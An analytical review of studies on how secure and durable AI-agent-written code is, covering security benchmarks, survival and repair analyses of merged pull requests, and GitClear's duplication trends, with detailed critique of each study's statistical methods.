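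Up to early 2026, models became much better at writing working code, but the share of it that was secure did not grow. Claude Opus 4.6 got many more features working than Claude Sonnet 4, but nearly all the additional ones were vulnerable. The secure share has since tripled. Endor's April report described security as "essentially unchanged" since the original paper, which was fair at the time but is now out of date.

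Claude Fable 5.1 produced about as many vulnerable solutions as Claude Sonnet 4. A team that merged everything that passed the functional tests would get 57 more working features from the newer model, and 89 security flaws instead of 85. Each working feature is therefore less likely to be vulnerable, although the number of flaws per request has not fallen.

Haynes notes that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have almost the same secure share although they come from different companies, and suspects that this reflects the problem more than any one model. Two models are not much evidence for a ceiling, and the scores are uncertain by a few points. Compagna's *OpenAI Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) gave that model 70.9% and 23.5% in July, but Endor's September figures are 67.6% and 20.1%. Endor also gives no credit when an agent recovers the published fix instead of working out its own, which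 lowers some models' scores more than others.

In one task that Claude Fable 5.1 solved, the order of two lines determines whether the code is secure. The task concerns Vyper, a compiler for blockchain programs. When a program copies an array, the compiled code must copy the data before recording the new length. According to Haynes, if these two lines are swapped, every functional test still passes, but a program that assigns an array to part of itself can write outside the memory set aside for it. He also estimates that reviewing the 156 working solutions by hand to find the flawed ones would cost $7,800, at half an hour per solution and $100 an hour, compared with $672 for producing them. The half hour is an assumption, and a reviewer might need far longer to notice a flaw like the swapped lines.

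The SusVibes paper also compares two generations of Gemini. With SWE-agent, Gemini 3 Pro made twice as many features work as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the additional tasks it solved may be harder to secure, Zhao and colleagues compared security only on tasks that all four of their models had solved. On these, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. They take this as a sign that the later stages of training improve function more than security. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any one agent, so the comparison covers few solutions, and with SWE-agent the newer model was the more secure of the two.

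### Veracode's flat average

Veracode, which sells security testing, reports much less progress than Endor. It gives models 80 short coding tasks, each of which can be completed securely or insecurely. Security Today's *AI-Generated Code Poses Major Security Risks* (2025) reported that models introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases in the 2025 round, a pass rate of 55%. Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56%. The best model of summer 2026, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, and six of the eleven new models scored between 50% and 53%.

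The average is a poor measure of progress because it covers more than 100 models, most of them from earlier rounds. If 100 old models averaged 55%, eleven new ones would have to average about 65% to raise the overall figure by one point. The new models' own scores are better evidence, and they suggest that most models have barely improved on these tasks. Neither size nor specialisation seems to help, since Veracode found that large, medium and small models all averaged 51–53% and that models built for coding did no better than general ones.

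The overall pass rate is near 50%, but results vary widely by type of flaw. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, a blog post about the report, gives pass rates of around 83% for SQL injection and 87% for weak cryptography, but only 15% for cross-site scripting and 12% for log injection. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form; in cross-site scripting, they get a script into a page that other people open; and in log injection, they plant false entries in a program's records. Pass rates also depend on the programming language, with about 63% for Python and 30% for Java.

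Timing may explain part of the disagreement with Endor. GPT-5.5 led Veracode's summer round, but the largest gains on SusVibes came from models that Endor tested later. The tasks also differ. Veracode's are short and, according to Trent, give no security guidance, while Endor's agents can explore a whole project and are told to follow good security practice. So Veracode's results are more relevant to someone who asks a chatbot for a function, and Endor's to a team that runs agents on its own code.

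### Faults that remain in whole applications

Theori, a security company, had five models from Anthropic and OpenAI build 28 entire applications, then scanned them with its own testing product. According to Help Net Security's *The AI code vulnerabilities that grow with your app*, the scans produced 8,827 detections. Theori merged the duplicates and tried to build a working attack for each of the rest, which left 434 confirmed findings, about one for every twenty detections. Some of the discarded detections may have been real flaws that Theori couldn't exploit, but a raw scanner count is clearly a poor measure of how many attacks would succeed.

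Theori expected many injection flaws but found hardly any. The models used safe methods for database queries without being asked, and they sanitised user input. This fits Veracode's high pass rate for SQL injection but not its 15% pass rate for cross-site scripting. A likely reason for the difference is that modern web frameworks automatically neutralise scripts in ordinary text, which can protect an application even if its author never considered the problem. Short isolated tasks may lack this protection, and it doesn't cover every case in real projects. The Wagtail link is an example of cross-site scripting where the code has to do its own checking.

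Three kinds of flaws remained common:

- Missing resource limits made up 21% of the findings and appeared in nearly every project. For example, an application may let a user request a million records at once, or upload a file of any size. Andrew Wesie, Theori's chief technology officer, explains that the right limit depends on how much traffic the service should handle, and often nobody has written that down in the code.
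- Exposed secrets accounted for nearly half of the critical findings. Many applications kept a default key from a quick-start template. If the application uses that key to sign login tokens, anyone who knows it can forge a login. The application works perfectly well with the default key, so functional tests pass.
- Access control flaws, such as the missing ownership check in the invoice function, made up 11% of findings in the small applications but 28% in a large content management system. An agent can easily add one ownership check, but in a system with hundreds of endpoints it tends to miss a few.

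The 11% and 28% are shares of all findings, so the increase could partly mean that other flaws were rarer in the large system. Help Net Security describes the agents' work on that system as a rewrite of an old codebase, while Xint's *The Top Security Vulnerabilities Generated by AI Code*, Theori's own page for the study, describes it as "hardening" a mature one. If the agents kept some of the old code, human programmers may have written some of the flaws.

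DryRun Security, another vendor, had Claude Code, Codex and Gemini each build a web application for tracking children's allergies and a browser game, one pull request at a time, and scanned every request. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that 26 of the 30 pull requests contained at least one vulnerability. It also reports 143 issues in total, but these come from 38 scans, apparently including scans of the full codebases before and after the work, so some issues were probably counted more than once. The six finished applications had 53 issues between them. DryRun relied on its own scanner. Theori confirmed its findings with working attacks, but the article mentions no attempt by DryRun to do so.

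The agents wrote security protections but did not always apply them where they were needed. Every codebase contained code for rate limiting, which stops a user from sending too many requests, but no agent had connected it to the application. In the games, the agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests but left it off the separate live connection that players use during a game. Similarly, the code in the aiohttp-session example stores a maximum age but never uses it. Such flaws are easy to miss in review because the protection appears in the code, and a reviewer has to trace whether anything calls it.

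The web application had nine issues before the agents began. Claude Code's version finished with 13, Gemini's with 11 and Codex's with eight, so adding features with an agent doesn't always leave the code with more flaws.

### Comparisons with human programmers

None of these newer tests shows whether human programmers would have done better. BaxBench has no human score, and the accounts of the Veracode, Theori and DryRun tests report no comparison with people who did the same tasks. Trent repeats a claim that AI-generated code has 2.7 times as many vulnerabilities as human code, but he attributes it only to unnamed "secondary analyses".

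SusVibes contains human code but can't fairly compare human programmers with AI agents, because it includes only tasks where the original programmer's code worked but failed the security tests. That code would therefore score 100% for function and 0% for security. Even the weakest agent scores above 0% for security, but this doesn't show that it is a safer programmer than the human.

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (Asare, Nagappan and Asokan), one of the better-known studies in favour of AI, had Copilot write code at places where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot reproduced the vulnerability about 33% of the time and the later fix about 25% of the time. The study concluded that Copilot was not as bad as the humans, but its sample was designed to include only cases where the humans had failed.

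In *SecureVibeBench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks can't fairly compare humans and agents because they don't recreate the situations in which developers introduced the vulnerabilities. Their benchmark recreates those situations in 105 C and C++ tasks. This puts the agent in a position closer to the original programmer's, but the benchmark still selects situations in which a human made a mistake.

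Two early experiments made a fairer comparison by giving the same tasks to programmers with and without AI. Perry and colleagues (2022) found that participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. But in *Lost at C*, Sandoval and colleagues had 58 students write a shopping list program in C, and those with an AI assistant introduced critical security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the control group. Both results could be right, because the tasks were different and people make many memory errors in C even without AI. Both experiments used assistants from around 2022 that suggested code while a person did the programming, so they are poor evidence about agents that write whole features on their own.

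## Rewrites and bug fixes after the code is merged

Unlike the security benchmarks, merged code lets researchers compare agents with human programmers. Both now contribute to many open-source projects, and the version history shows what happened to every line they added. Researchers have used these histories to test whether agent code changes sooner than human code and whether it needs more repairs, but their answers to both questions conflict. Some of the conflict comes from studying different agents, but a surprising amount comes from technical choices that most readers would skip over.

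### How soon agent code changes

GitClear, which tracks code churn, has reported that developers rewrite more code within two weeks of writing it as AI assistants spread. In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman's group tested what it calls the disposable code hypothesis, that projects merge agent code quickly and soon change or delete it. The data came from AIDev, a public collection of pull requests by five agents: GitHub Copilot, OpenAI Codex, Cursor, Claude Code and Devin. After removing archived, unlicensed and very small projects, the researchers had 2,794 merged pull requests from 215 projects, 1,467 by agents and 1,327 by humans. They followed each of the 648,959 added lines until somebody changed or deleted it, or until the end of 2025, at least five months after every merge.

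Developers changed lines written by AI agents later than lines written by humans. By the end of 2025, they had changed 28.0% of the agent lines and 34.5% of the human lines. Within the same project, the hazard ratio for changes to agent lines relative to human lines was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.93).

This result weights every pull request equally, however many lines it added. The paper explains why with a made-up project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody touches. Counted by line, 91% of the new code has changed, but counted by pull request, only 1% has. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly reflects a single event. When the researchers weighted every line equally in the real data, the hazard ratio rose to 0.91, with an interval from 0.69 to 1.20, so the difference could be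 due to chance.

The difference also emerges over months. The hazard ratio was 1.01 in the first 14 days, 0.85 from then until day 90, and 0.65 after that. GitClear's two-week window would therefore have shown almost no difference in these projects.

Only Copilot, with a hazard ratio of 0.75, and Codex, with 0.69, account for the lower average. Devin, which its maker sells as an autonomous engineer, was level with humans at 0.96. Cursor (1.81) and Claude Code (1.66) had ratios above 1, but they contributed only 44 and 31 pull requests, and both intervals run from below 1 to above 3, so the data are too limited to support a conclusion about either.

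Merge dates also complicate the comparison. The median merge date was June 18, 2025 for pull requests from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, and April 9 for those from humans and Devin. Among pull requests merged from mid-May onwards, Devin's hazard ratio drops to 0.61, so its apparent disadvantage may have been due to timing. When the researchers compared code only within the same project and month, the ratio for the other four agents was 0.96, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.24. This estimate is imprecise because few projects merged both agent and human code in the same month. The study is good evidence that code from Copilot, Codex and Devin did not change sooner than human code, but weaker evidence that it lasts longer.

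### Eighty-eight versions of one analysis

In a follow-up, Rahman and colleagues tested how far such results depend on the researchers' own choices by analysing the same pull requests in 88 ways. Forty-four of the analyses cover Devin and 44 cover the other four agents, which the team calls human-supervised because a developer directs them. The analyses differ in which lines they include, how they track a line through later edits, and what they count as a change. Some count lines, some pull requests, and some hunks (blocks of consecutive added lines). Half compare code across all projects, and half only within each project.

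Third-party code caused the largest distortion. When a tool updates a copied library or rebuilds a machine-generated bundle, it replaces thousands of lines at once. In this dataset, 96% of such lines came from human pull requests, and most of those were in one bundled file.

With these lines included, 46.5% of human lines changed, compared with about 21% of agent lines. In a comparison across projects, agent code then had a hazard ratio below 0.4, which suggests it changed at well under half the human rate. Without these lines, the ratio was about 0.9. Including them could therefore lead researchers to conclude mistakenly, largely because of one rebuilt file, that agent code is far more durable than human code. Comparing within projects reduces this distortion because the file can affect only the project that contains it. With the file included, the within-project ratios were 0.78 for the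 supervised agents and 0.72 for Devin, and neither differed significantly from 1.

Tracking a line by its number creates a different error. If somebody inserts fifteen lines at the top of a file, the old line 40 becomes line 55, and a program that checks line 40 finds different text and reports a change. This method also treats a renamed file as a deleted one. After checking 299 lines by hand, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only 36% of the changes it reported had really happened. Their preferred method recognises a line even after it moves or its file is renamed. About 99% of the changes that method reported were real, though it missed around 7% of the changes that occurred.

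For Devin, the result also depends on what the researchers count. The hazard ratio across projects was 0.90 by line, 1.19 by pull request and 1.56 by hunk. One pull request explains most of this spread. In the pdfme project, Devin added 36,537 lines at once, and developers later changed only 4.8% of them. Those lines make up 42% of all Devin's lines in the dataset. Without that pull request, the ratio by line rises from 0.90 to 1.42.

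### Why 644,177 lines are not 644,177 observations

For Devin, the choice that mattered most was how to calculate the width of the confidence interval. Lines in a project change together. If a developer reformats a file and alters 2,000 of Devin's lines, that one decision provides far less evidence about Devin than 2,000 independent changes would. The simplest method ignores this and treats each line as an independent observation. Clustering the standard errors by repository treats lines from the same project as related, so the certainty of the result depends mainly on the number of projects.

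For Devin's lines, the standard error was 0.008 when lines were treated as independent and 0.38 with clustering, so assuming independence gives an interval about 50 times too narrow. The table shows how many of the 88 versions led to each verdict on agent code under three ways of calculating the standard errors.

| Agent code and comparison | Verdict | Independent lines | Clustered by pull request | Clustered by repository |
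|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devin, across projects | Changes sooner | 15 | 9 | 3 |
| | No difference | 2 | 13 | 18 |
| | Changes later | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Devin, within projects | Changes sooner | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| | No difference | 4 | 20 | 22 |
| | Changes later | 11 | 1 | 0 |
| Supervised agents, across projects | Changes sooner | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| | No difference | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| | Changes later | 21 | 13 | 13 |
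| Supervised agents, within projects | Changes sooner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| | No difference | 0 | 9 | 10 |
| | Changes later | 21 | 12 | 11 |

When lines are treated as independent and Devin is compared across projects, 15 of the 22 versions of the analysis indicate that its code changes sooner than human code. With clustering by repository, only three do, and all three count hunks. To see what chance alone would produce, the researchers shuffled the labels "Devin" and "human" among the pull requests 500 times and reran the analyses. About a third of the runs gave three or more such results.

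This does not show that Devin's code is as stable as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, so the comparison within projects would reliably detect a difference only if Devin's code changed at less than a third or more than three times the human rate. In the first week after a merge, Devin's lines changed at 1.72 times the human rate within the same projects, but the researchers had picked that week after looking at the data. When they chose the period using a random half of the projects and tested it on the other half, the effect did not reappear in any of five attempts.

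The result for the supervised agents is more robust. Shuffled labels rarely produced as many "changes later" verdicts as the real data, and the one within-project analysis that gave the opposite result used the unreliable line numbers. But Copilot was the only agent whose own hazard ratio was clearly below 1, at 0.65. The finding that agent code lasts longer is therefore about Copilot code, nearly all of which was merged between May and July 2025.

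These choices also help to explain why other studies disagree. According to Rahman and colleagues, Popescu and colleagues found that human commits kept all their added lines slightly more often than commits from any of five agents. The checks were made after three days, one week and three weeks. A commit fails this test if a single line is edited. *Will It Survive?* also found no advantage for agents that early. Kraishan counted later commits to the most-changed file of each pull request over 90 days, relative to the size of the pull request. By that measure, Claude Code, Copilot and Cursor had less churn than humans, and Codex and Devin had about the same.

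### Whether agent code needs more repairs

Xia and Miller followed the lines added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. They recorded why lines changed as well as when, because only repairs indicate a latent defect. Like the studies by Rahman's group, theirs found no sign that agent code as a whole changes sooner (hazard ratio 1.11, interval 0.85 to 1.45).

The reasons for the changes did differ. Agent lines underwent corrective maintenance at a 46% higher rate than human lines in one statistical model and 49% higher in another. Both estimates are uncertain, with intervals that extend down to increases of only 2% and 5%. Bug fixes accounted for most of the difference. Six months after the merge, they had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines. Security fixes and reverts (commits that undo an earlier one) were also somewhat more frequent for agent lines,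 but chance could explain those differences.

Agent code can need more bug fixes than human code and still change at a similar overall rate, because bug fixes are a small part of all changes. Within six months, bug fixes changed 40 of every 1,000 agent lines and 27 of every 1,000 human lines. Over the whole study, developers changed 242 of every 1,000 agent lines and 344 of every 1,000 human lines for any reason, though the agent lines were newer on average and had less time to change. Developers also changed agent lines about half as often as human lines for formatting, and a little over a quarter as often for merges and releases.

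Those other changes could create a false excess of repairs. If a release replaces a line, nobody can fix a bug in it afterwards, so a group that loses fewer lines this way has more left to repair. The Fine-Gray model, which gave 46%, keeps the replaced lines, while the Cox model, which gave 49%, drops each line once something else has changed it. If early replacement explained the excess, the Cox estimate should be much lower than the Fine-Gray estimate, but it is slightly higher.

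Xia and Miller also ran automatic scanners on each commit. Per line of source code, agent commits introduced 14% more security warnings than human commits, and 51% more of the most severe kind. They also introduced 10% more warnings about outside libraries with known vulnerabilities. These differences are too large for chance to explain, but scanners raise many false alarms. Since security fixes weren't significantly more common on agent lines, the extra warnings may have been harmless, or the weaknesses may still be in the code, unnoticed.

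### Counting repairs by pull request

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, checked whether a later pull request had actually repaired an earlier one. They took merged pull requests from AIDev projects with at least 500 GitHub stars (a measure of popularity) and, for each one, looked for another pull request within 30 days that AIDev had classified as a fix and that changed at least one of the same files. They found such a candidate after 22.9% of agent merges.

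Many candidate fixes repaired something else in the same file, so the researchers had to check them. Two people labeled 50 pairs and agreed on 45, and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the remaining thousands. One of the researchers rechecked 60 pairs that the model had classified as genuine repairs and found that 54 were. Of the 4,505 agent merges, 4.5% had a verified fix. Counting every later "fix" to the same file would have given a rate five times as high.

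Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared agent and human pull requests using only the months for which they had both. A verified fix followed 3.68% of agent merges and 2.34% of human merges, a difference of about 13 per 1,000 merges. Within the same projects, the odds ratio was 1.62, with an interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The difference was visible from the first day, and in both groups half of the month's repairs came within a week.

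The way AIDev collects human pull requests probably inflates this ratio. AIDev is meant to include every recognisable agent pull request, but it has only about eight human ones per project over six months, which is unlikely to be all of them. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues searched these same lists for repairs. They found that people made 89% of the repairs to human code but only 27% of the repairs to agent code, so missing human pull requests would hide a larger share of the repairs to human code. If AIDev contained half of the repairs made by people, the true rates would be roughly 4.7% for agents and 4.4% for humans, which would nearly close the gap. The actual proportion is unknown.

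Rahman and colleagues checked a sample of AIDev's "human" pull requests and estimated that 21% came from bots, mostly tools that update libraries. Bots add so few lines that they hardly affect a study that counts lines, but they matter when each pull request counts once. *Who Finishes the Job?* mentions no step that removes them. If bots made up 21% of its human group too, and none of their routine updates needed repairs, the rate for people would be about 3.0%, and the gap would shrink by nearly half.

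The comparison also has little data on some of the five agents. It includes only merges that were at least 30 days old on June 28, 2025, which leaves four pull requests from Cursor and no verified repairs to Copilot's code. OpenAI released Codex on May 16, so the comparison includes merges from only about its first two weeks. Much of the agent code in this comparison is therefore probably Devin's, whereas Copilot and Codex account for the favourable result in *Will It Survive?*.

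Xia and Miller studied yet another mix of agents. They identified agents by names, email addresses and signatures in the commits, but Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that fewer than 2% of Codex commits carry any such mark. Xia and Miller may therefore have counted most Codex code as human. They also reported all agents as one group, so readers can't tell whether, for example, Claude Code needed more repairs than Copilot.

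### How the label on a commit changes the answer

Xia and Miller's result depends on correctly identifying which changes were repairs. Developers rarely record this in a standard way, so researchers usually infer it from the commit message, where words such as "fix" can be misleading. In the open-source project lingo.dev, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed 128 lines that Devin had written, but it only restyled the code. Keyword rules still count it as a bug fix, and because Xia and Miller count lines, a commit like this would add 128 repairs to an agent's record.

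Classification mistakes could affect Devin's code and human code differently. Edits that change only names, values or layout make up 14.2% of the classifiable changes to Devin's lines and 5.8% of those to human lines. If developers often describe these edits as fixes, keyword rules will overstate how often Devin's code was faulty.

Rahman and colleagues tested a set of keyword rules and three language models on the 5,303 commits that had changed lines in their dataset, and a person labeled 618 of the commits by hand. The table shows the share of commits each method classified as repairs.

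| Method | Code from supervised agents | Devin's code | Human code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 36.2% | 30.6% | 34.2% |
| Majority vote of three language models | 23.1% | 23.3% | 22.5% |
| Same vote, adjusted for its errors against the human labels | 24.0% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Human labels, 618 commits only | 28.1% | 19.3% | 21.1% |

The keyword rules make Devin's code look less faulty than human code, the language models' labels show no difference, and the human labels make the supervised agents look worse. The language models' labels are more trustworthy than the keyword rules because they agree more closely with the human labels. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the keyword rules scored 0.38 and the models scored about 0.7, which matches how well two people agreed with each other.

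The human labels are stronger evidence, but the difference they show may be specific to the sample. It's no longer significant after a correction for testing two groups of agents. The language models found nearly the same gap in the 618 labeled commits, but no gap in the 4,155 unlabeled commits they could classify for the supervised agents and humans. These figures measure repairs as a share of all changes, not per line of code. But agent code in this dataset didn't change sooner overall, so equal shares imply that it didn't need more repairs.

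*Will It Survive?* classified changes by keyword and found that repairs made up 35.6% of the changes to agent code and 32.5% of the changes to human code. Part of this gap comes from clearer commit messages on the changes to agent code. The keyword rules could not classify 10.6% of those changes, compared with 15.9% of the changes to human code. Among the changes the rules could classify, repairs made up 39.8% for agent code and 38.6% for human code, which reduces the gap from about three percentage points to about one.

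Xia and Miller used a more careful method than keywords alone. They combined each commit's message with the types of file it changed, and asked a language model about the unclear cases. One of them labeled 100 random commits by hand, and the method's agreement with those labels was 0.94 on the same scale. That is much higher than the 0.68 between two people in the Rahman study, although Xia and Miller's finer categories include easy ones such as documentation.

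About a third of the agent lines labeled as later needing a bug fix would have to be mislabeled to erase the difference between 4.0% and 2.7%, assuming no such errors for human lines. A method with a score of 0.94 shouldn't make that many mistakes. But the check counted commits, while the result counts lines, so a few wrong labels on very large commits could greatly affect the result. Rahman and colleagues also applied Xia and Miller's design to their own data and likewise found no significant difference in the overall rate of change, but whether agent code needed more repairs depended on which classifier they used.

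### Differences in the work

Agents and people may receive different tasks, which could affect how soon their code changes, regardless of its quality. In *Will It Survive?*, 41.3% of pull requests from the supervised agents were fixes, compared with 35.0% of human ones, while Devin wrote more new features. The supervised agents also wrote more tests, and developers tend to leave tests unchanged. Among pull requests of the same type within the same project, the hazard ratio for the supervised agents was 0.77, almost the same as before.

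Whether a line lasts seems to depend a lot on which file it is in. Adjusting for a file's age, how often it had recently changed and whether it contained tests removed about a quarter of the difference between agent and human code. The researchers also tried to predict which files with agent code would change later. A simple model that used only a file's size and recent changes did better than one that analysed the words in the code.

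Nobody has done an equally thorough check for repairs. Xia and Miller adjusted for the role of each file, such as source code or documentation, but two changes to source code can differ greatly in difficulty. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues compared merges within the same project without separating fixes from features. If agents receive more bug reports to work on, they work more often in parts of the code where bugs are common, and their changes might need more repairs regardless of who made them. However, the paper cites a study in which agent pull requests were smaller than human ones. Smaller changes should need fewer repairs, so adjusting for size might widen the gap.

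### Merging without review

Agent code often gets little scrutiny. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agent pull requests have no recorded human review. If reviewers would have caught some of the faults, limited review could explain part of the excess repairs, and reducing them would require better review as well as better agents.

Xia and Miller calculated a separate hazard ratio for agent code in each of 177 projects, then tested whether six features of the projects predicted a higher ratio. The only significant predictor was the share of pull requests merged without review. For every 10 percentage points more unreviewed merges, the hazard ratio was about 6% higher.

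The paper concludes that projects that merge agent code without review carry the largest burden. The data don't fully support this because they cover all unreviewed merges, including those of human code. The hazard ratio also counts every later change, not just repairs. The confidence interval barely excludes zero effect, the researchers chose their six predictors after exploring the data, and all six together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. The paper also claims that weak testing, like missing review, is linked to a higher burden. But in its results, projects that changed more test files had a higher burden on agent code, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. That estimate is too uncertain to support either view.

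The evidence from individual pull requests is mixed. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that, across all projects, agent pull requests that later needed a repair had spent slightly less time in review and drawn fewer comments. The pattern reversed when they compared pull requests within the same project and with the same number of files. Pull requests with ten times as many review comments and similar items had 2.4 times the odds of a later repair, and those with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds. This is probably because difficult changes attract discussion, need many attempts and still end up with faults. Review may well have prevented other faults in these pull requests, but this comparison can't detect them.

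### Agents that repair their own code

Fixing small faults also takes less effort with agents. A developer who wouldn't spend an hour on a minor bug may ask an agent to fix it. Agent code could therefore get more repairs than human code without having more faults, because people left similar faults in human code unfixed.

Xia and Miller's numbers fit this explanation. Agents made close to half of the bug fixes to agent lines. If that proportion also holds for the first six months, people had fixed bugs in a little over 2% of agent lines by then, compared with up to 2.7% of human lines. By this rough estimate, repairs by agents account for the whole excess in bug fixes to agent lines. But these repairs still take some human effort. A commit with Claude's signature may come from a developer who found the bug, told Claude Code what to change and checked the result.

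In Xia and Miller's data, agent-written lines had more bug fixes than human-written lines almost immediately after the merge, and still did at six months. If agents had merely repaired the same faults sooner, bug fixes to human code would have caught up over those months. Either agent code had more faults, or its faults were more likely to get fixed at all. Comparing how serious the faults were could help separate these explanations, but neither Xia and Miller nor Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did so.

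The studies also disagree about who does the repairs. According to *Who Finishes the Job?*, the agent that wrote the code also made 69.6% of the verified repairs to it, and for Copilot the share was 95%. These figures are probably too high, because AIDev's human pull requests end on June 28, 2025, while its agent pull requests continue through July. For agent code merged in June, the researchers could therefore find repairs by agents for a full 30 days, but repairs by humans for only part of that time. Rahman and colleagues found that people made most of the changes to agent code, whether measured by lines, commits or follow-up pull requests. Sawada and colleagues, whose study they cite, attribute about 83% of the maintenance of agent-created files to humans. Both findings cover all changes, not just repairs, and people may leave more of the bug fixing to agents.

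There is some evidence that people also end up with more repair work. Xia and Miller compared each project's share of agent code at the end of a month with its commits in the following month. When the share was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that a human commit was a repair were about 9% higher. Their model accounts for the number of commits and each project's usual level of repairs but, as described, not for other things that change over time. For example, a team preparing for a major release might both use agents more and fix more bugs, even if the agents' code was no worse than its own.

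## Duplication, complexity and warnings across whole projects

Studies that follow individual lines can count repairs, but some problems can't be traced to a single line. Suppose an agent writes a function to format invoice dates, although the project already has one. Like the hand-typed "30" in the invoice function, the duplicate does no harm until somebody updates only one of the two copies. To find problems like this, researchers measure whole projects, for instance by how much code is duplicated or how many warnings automatic tools raise.

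### GitClear's yearly reports

The best-known figures come from GitClear, which analyses code histories for its customers. Its software tracks churn over two weeks and sorts changed lines into categories such as added, updated, deleted, copied and moved. Developers often move lines to put shared code into a single function that the rest of the program can call, so GitClear treats moved lines as a sign of reuse and copied lines as a sign of duplication.

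GitClear (2024) analysed 153 million changed lines from 2020 to 2023 and projected that churn in 2024 would be double its 2021 level. GitClear's *AI Copilot Code Quality* (2025) extended the data to 211 million lines and the end of 2024, and found that copied lines outnumbered moved lines for the first time. According to GitClear's *Atlas of Developer Analytics*, a page of research summaries, moved code fell from 25% of changes in 2021 to under 10% in 2025, while copied code rose from 8% to 18%. The 2025 figures may be projections, because the 2025 report's data end in 2024 and it includes projections for the following year.

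The newest report, with the software company GitKraken, covers 623 million changes from 2023 to 2026. LeadDev's *Code maintainability plummets in the AI coding era* (2026) gives its main results:

| Measure | What it counts | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Duplication | Five or more consecutive meaningful lines that repeat | +81% |
| Moved code | Lines that developers relocate | −70% |
| Legacy refactoring | Changes to code that nobody had touched for over a year | −74% |
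| Functional connectivity | Calls to other functions in new commits | −35% |
| Error masking | Code that suppresses errors without examining the cause | +47% |

Error masking can turn a visible fault into a latent one. In the invoice function, an agent could catch the error that drafts cause and leave the due date blank. This would prevent the crash, which was the only sign that something was wrong.

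GitClear's yearly reports don't form one consistent series. LeadDev's article on the 2025 report described an eightfold rise during 2024 in blocks of five or more lines that duplicate adjacent code, while GitClear's page for that report gives four times as much "code cloning". Neither figure fits easily with a rise of 81% over a longer period that includes 2024, so the definitions or the sample of projects have probably changed. LeadDev also describes the 81% as a comparison with pre-AI times, but the new data begin in 2023, and GitClear had already found worrying signs in that year's code in its first report.

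### What else could explain the trend

Moved code can become a smaller share of all changes even if developers reuse as much code as before. Suppose a team changes 100 lines a week, 25 of them moved. With AI, the team adds another 150 lines a week and still moves 25. Moved lines fall from 25% to 10% of all changes, close to the drop GitClear reported.

In its 2026 figures, GitClear found AI assistance in only a quarter of commits. If those commits contained no moved lines and the others stayed as they were, moved code would fall by about 25%. AI-assisted commits may be larger than average, but they would have to supply 70% of all changed lines to explain the whole drop in moved code. Either a lot of AI-written code goes unrecognized, or developers are also moving less code when they work without AI.

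For years, GitClear could not link its trends to the people who used AI. Its slides in LeadDev's *Three Themes of AI Code Sabotage* (2025) show that it took yearly AI adoption figures from Stack Overflow and JetBrains surveys, and began collecting usage data from AI providers only in late 2025. Survey data can show only that AI use and duplication rose in the same years, and layoffs, new programming tools or a change in GitClear's customers could also have affected the figures.

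Direct usage data help, but heavy AI users differ from other developers in ways that could also affect output and churn. GitClear reports that, in its January 2026 research, heavy AI users produced 4 to 10 times as much durable code as non-users and 9 times as much churn. Their churn relative to durable output was therefore between 0.9 and 2.25 times that of non-users. According to *Developer Cohort Analysis AI Coding Output* (Harding, 2026), heavy users are more often senior engineers and more often work at startups, and people use AI more when their work is already going well. Each of these could raise output, and a startup that changes its product every week will have high churn with or without AI.

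### Reuse in agents' pull requests

GitClear counts repeated text, so it misses functions that do the same job as existing ones but are written differently. In *More Code, Less Reuse*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for such functions in pull requests by agents and humans. They used a model trained on code to turn each function into an embedding, a list of numbers meant to represent what the function does. For each new function in a pull request, they found the most similar function already in the project and recorded the similarity, which can be at most 1. The pull request's redundancy score is the highest similarity recorded for any of its new functions. If it adds three functions whose closest matches score 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, its redundancy score is 0.7.

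Agent pull requests had an average score of 0.287 and human ones 0.153, a difference too large for chance to explain. Huang and colleagues conclude that agents often ignore opportunities to reuse code. They may be right, but the score is weak evidence for this. All 617 pull requests came from one project, crewAI, because calculating the score takes a lot of computation. A pull request that adds more functions has more chances of a high score, and the paper doesn't report how many functions each group added or how it scores a pull request that adds none. If those count as zero, as the low averages suggest, agents could score higher just because they add functions more often. Most of the difference also came from scores between 0.3 and 0.8, where two functions may resemble each other without being duplicates.

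Agents and humans differed very little on simpler measures. Across 3,858 pull requests to popular Python projects, agents added 23.8 lines of code per changed file and humans 23.0, and both groups hardly ever added very complex code. Reviewers' comments were slightly less negative on agent pull requests than on human ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code makes reviewers less vigilant, but the tone of a comment is weak evidence about what the reviewer noticed.

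### A comparison with projects that did not adopt Cursor

To separate the effect of AI from other changes over the same period, *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) compared projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, with similar projects that didn't. Developers who use Cursor often save a file of instructions for the agent in their project, so the date the file first appears in the version history is roughly when the project adopted Cursor. The Carnegie Mellon University researchers found 806 open-source projects with at least ten stars that had adopted Cursor between January 2024 and March 2025. Most were small, with a median of 51 stars and three contributors.

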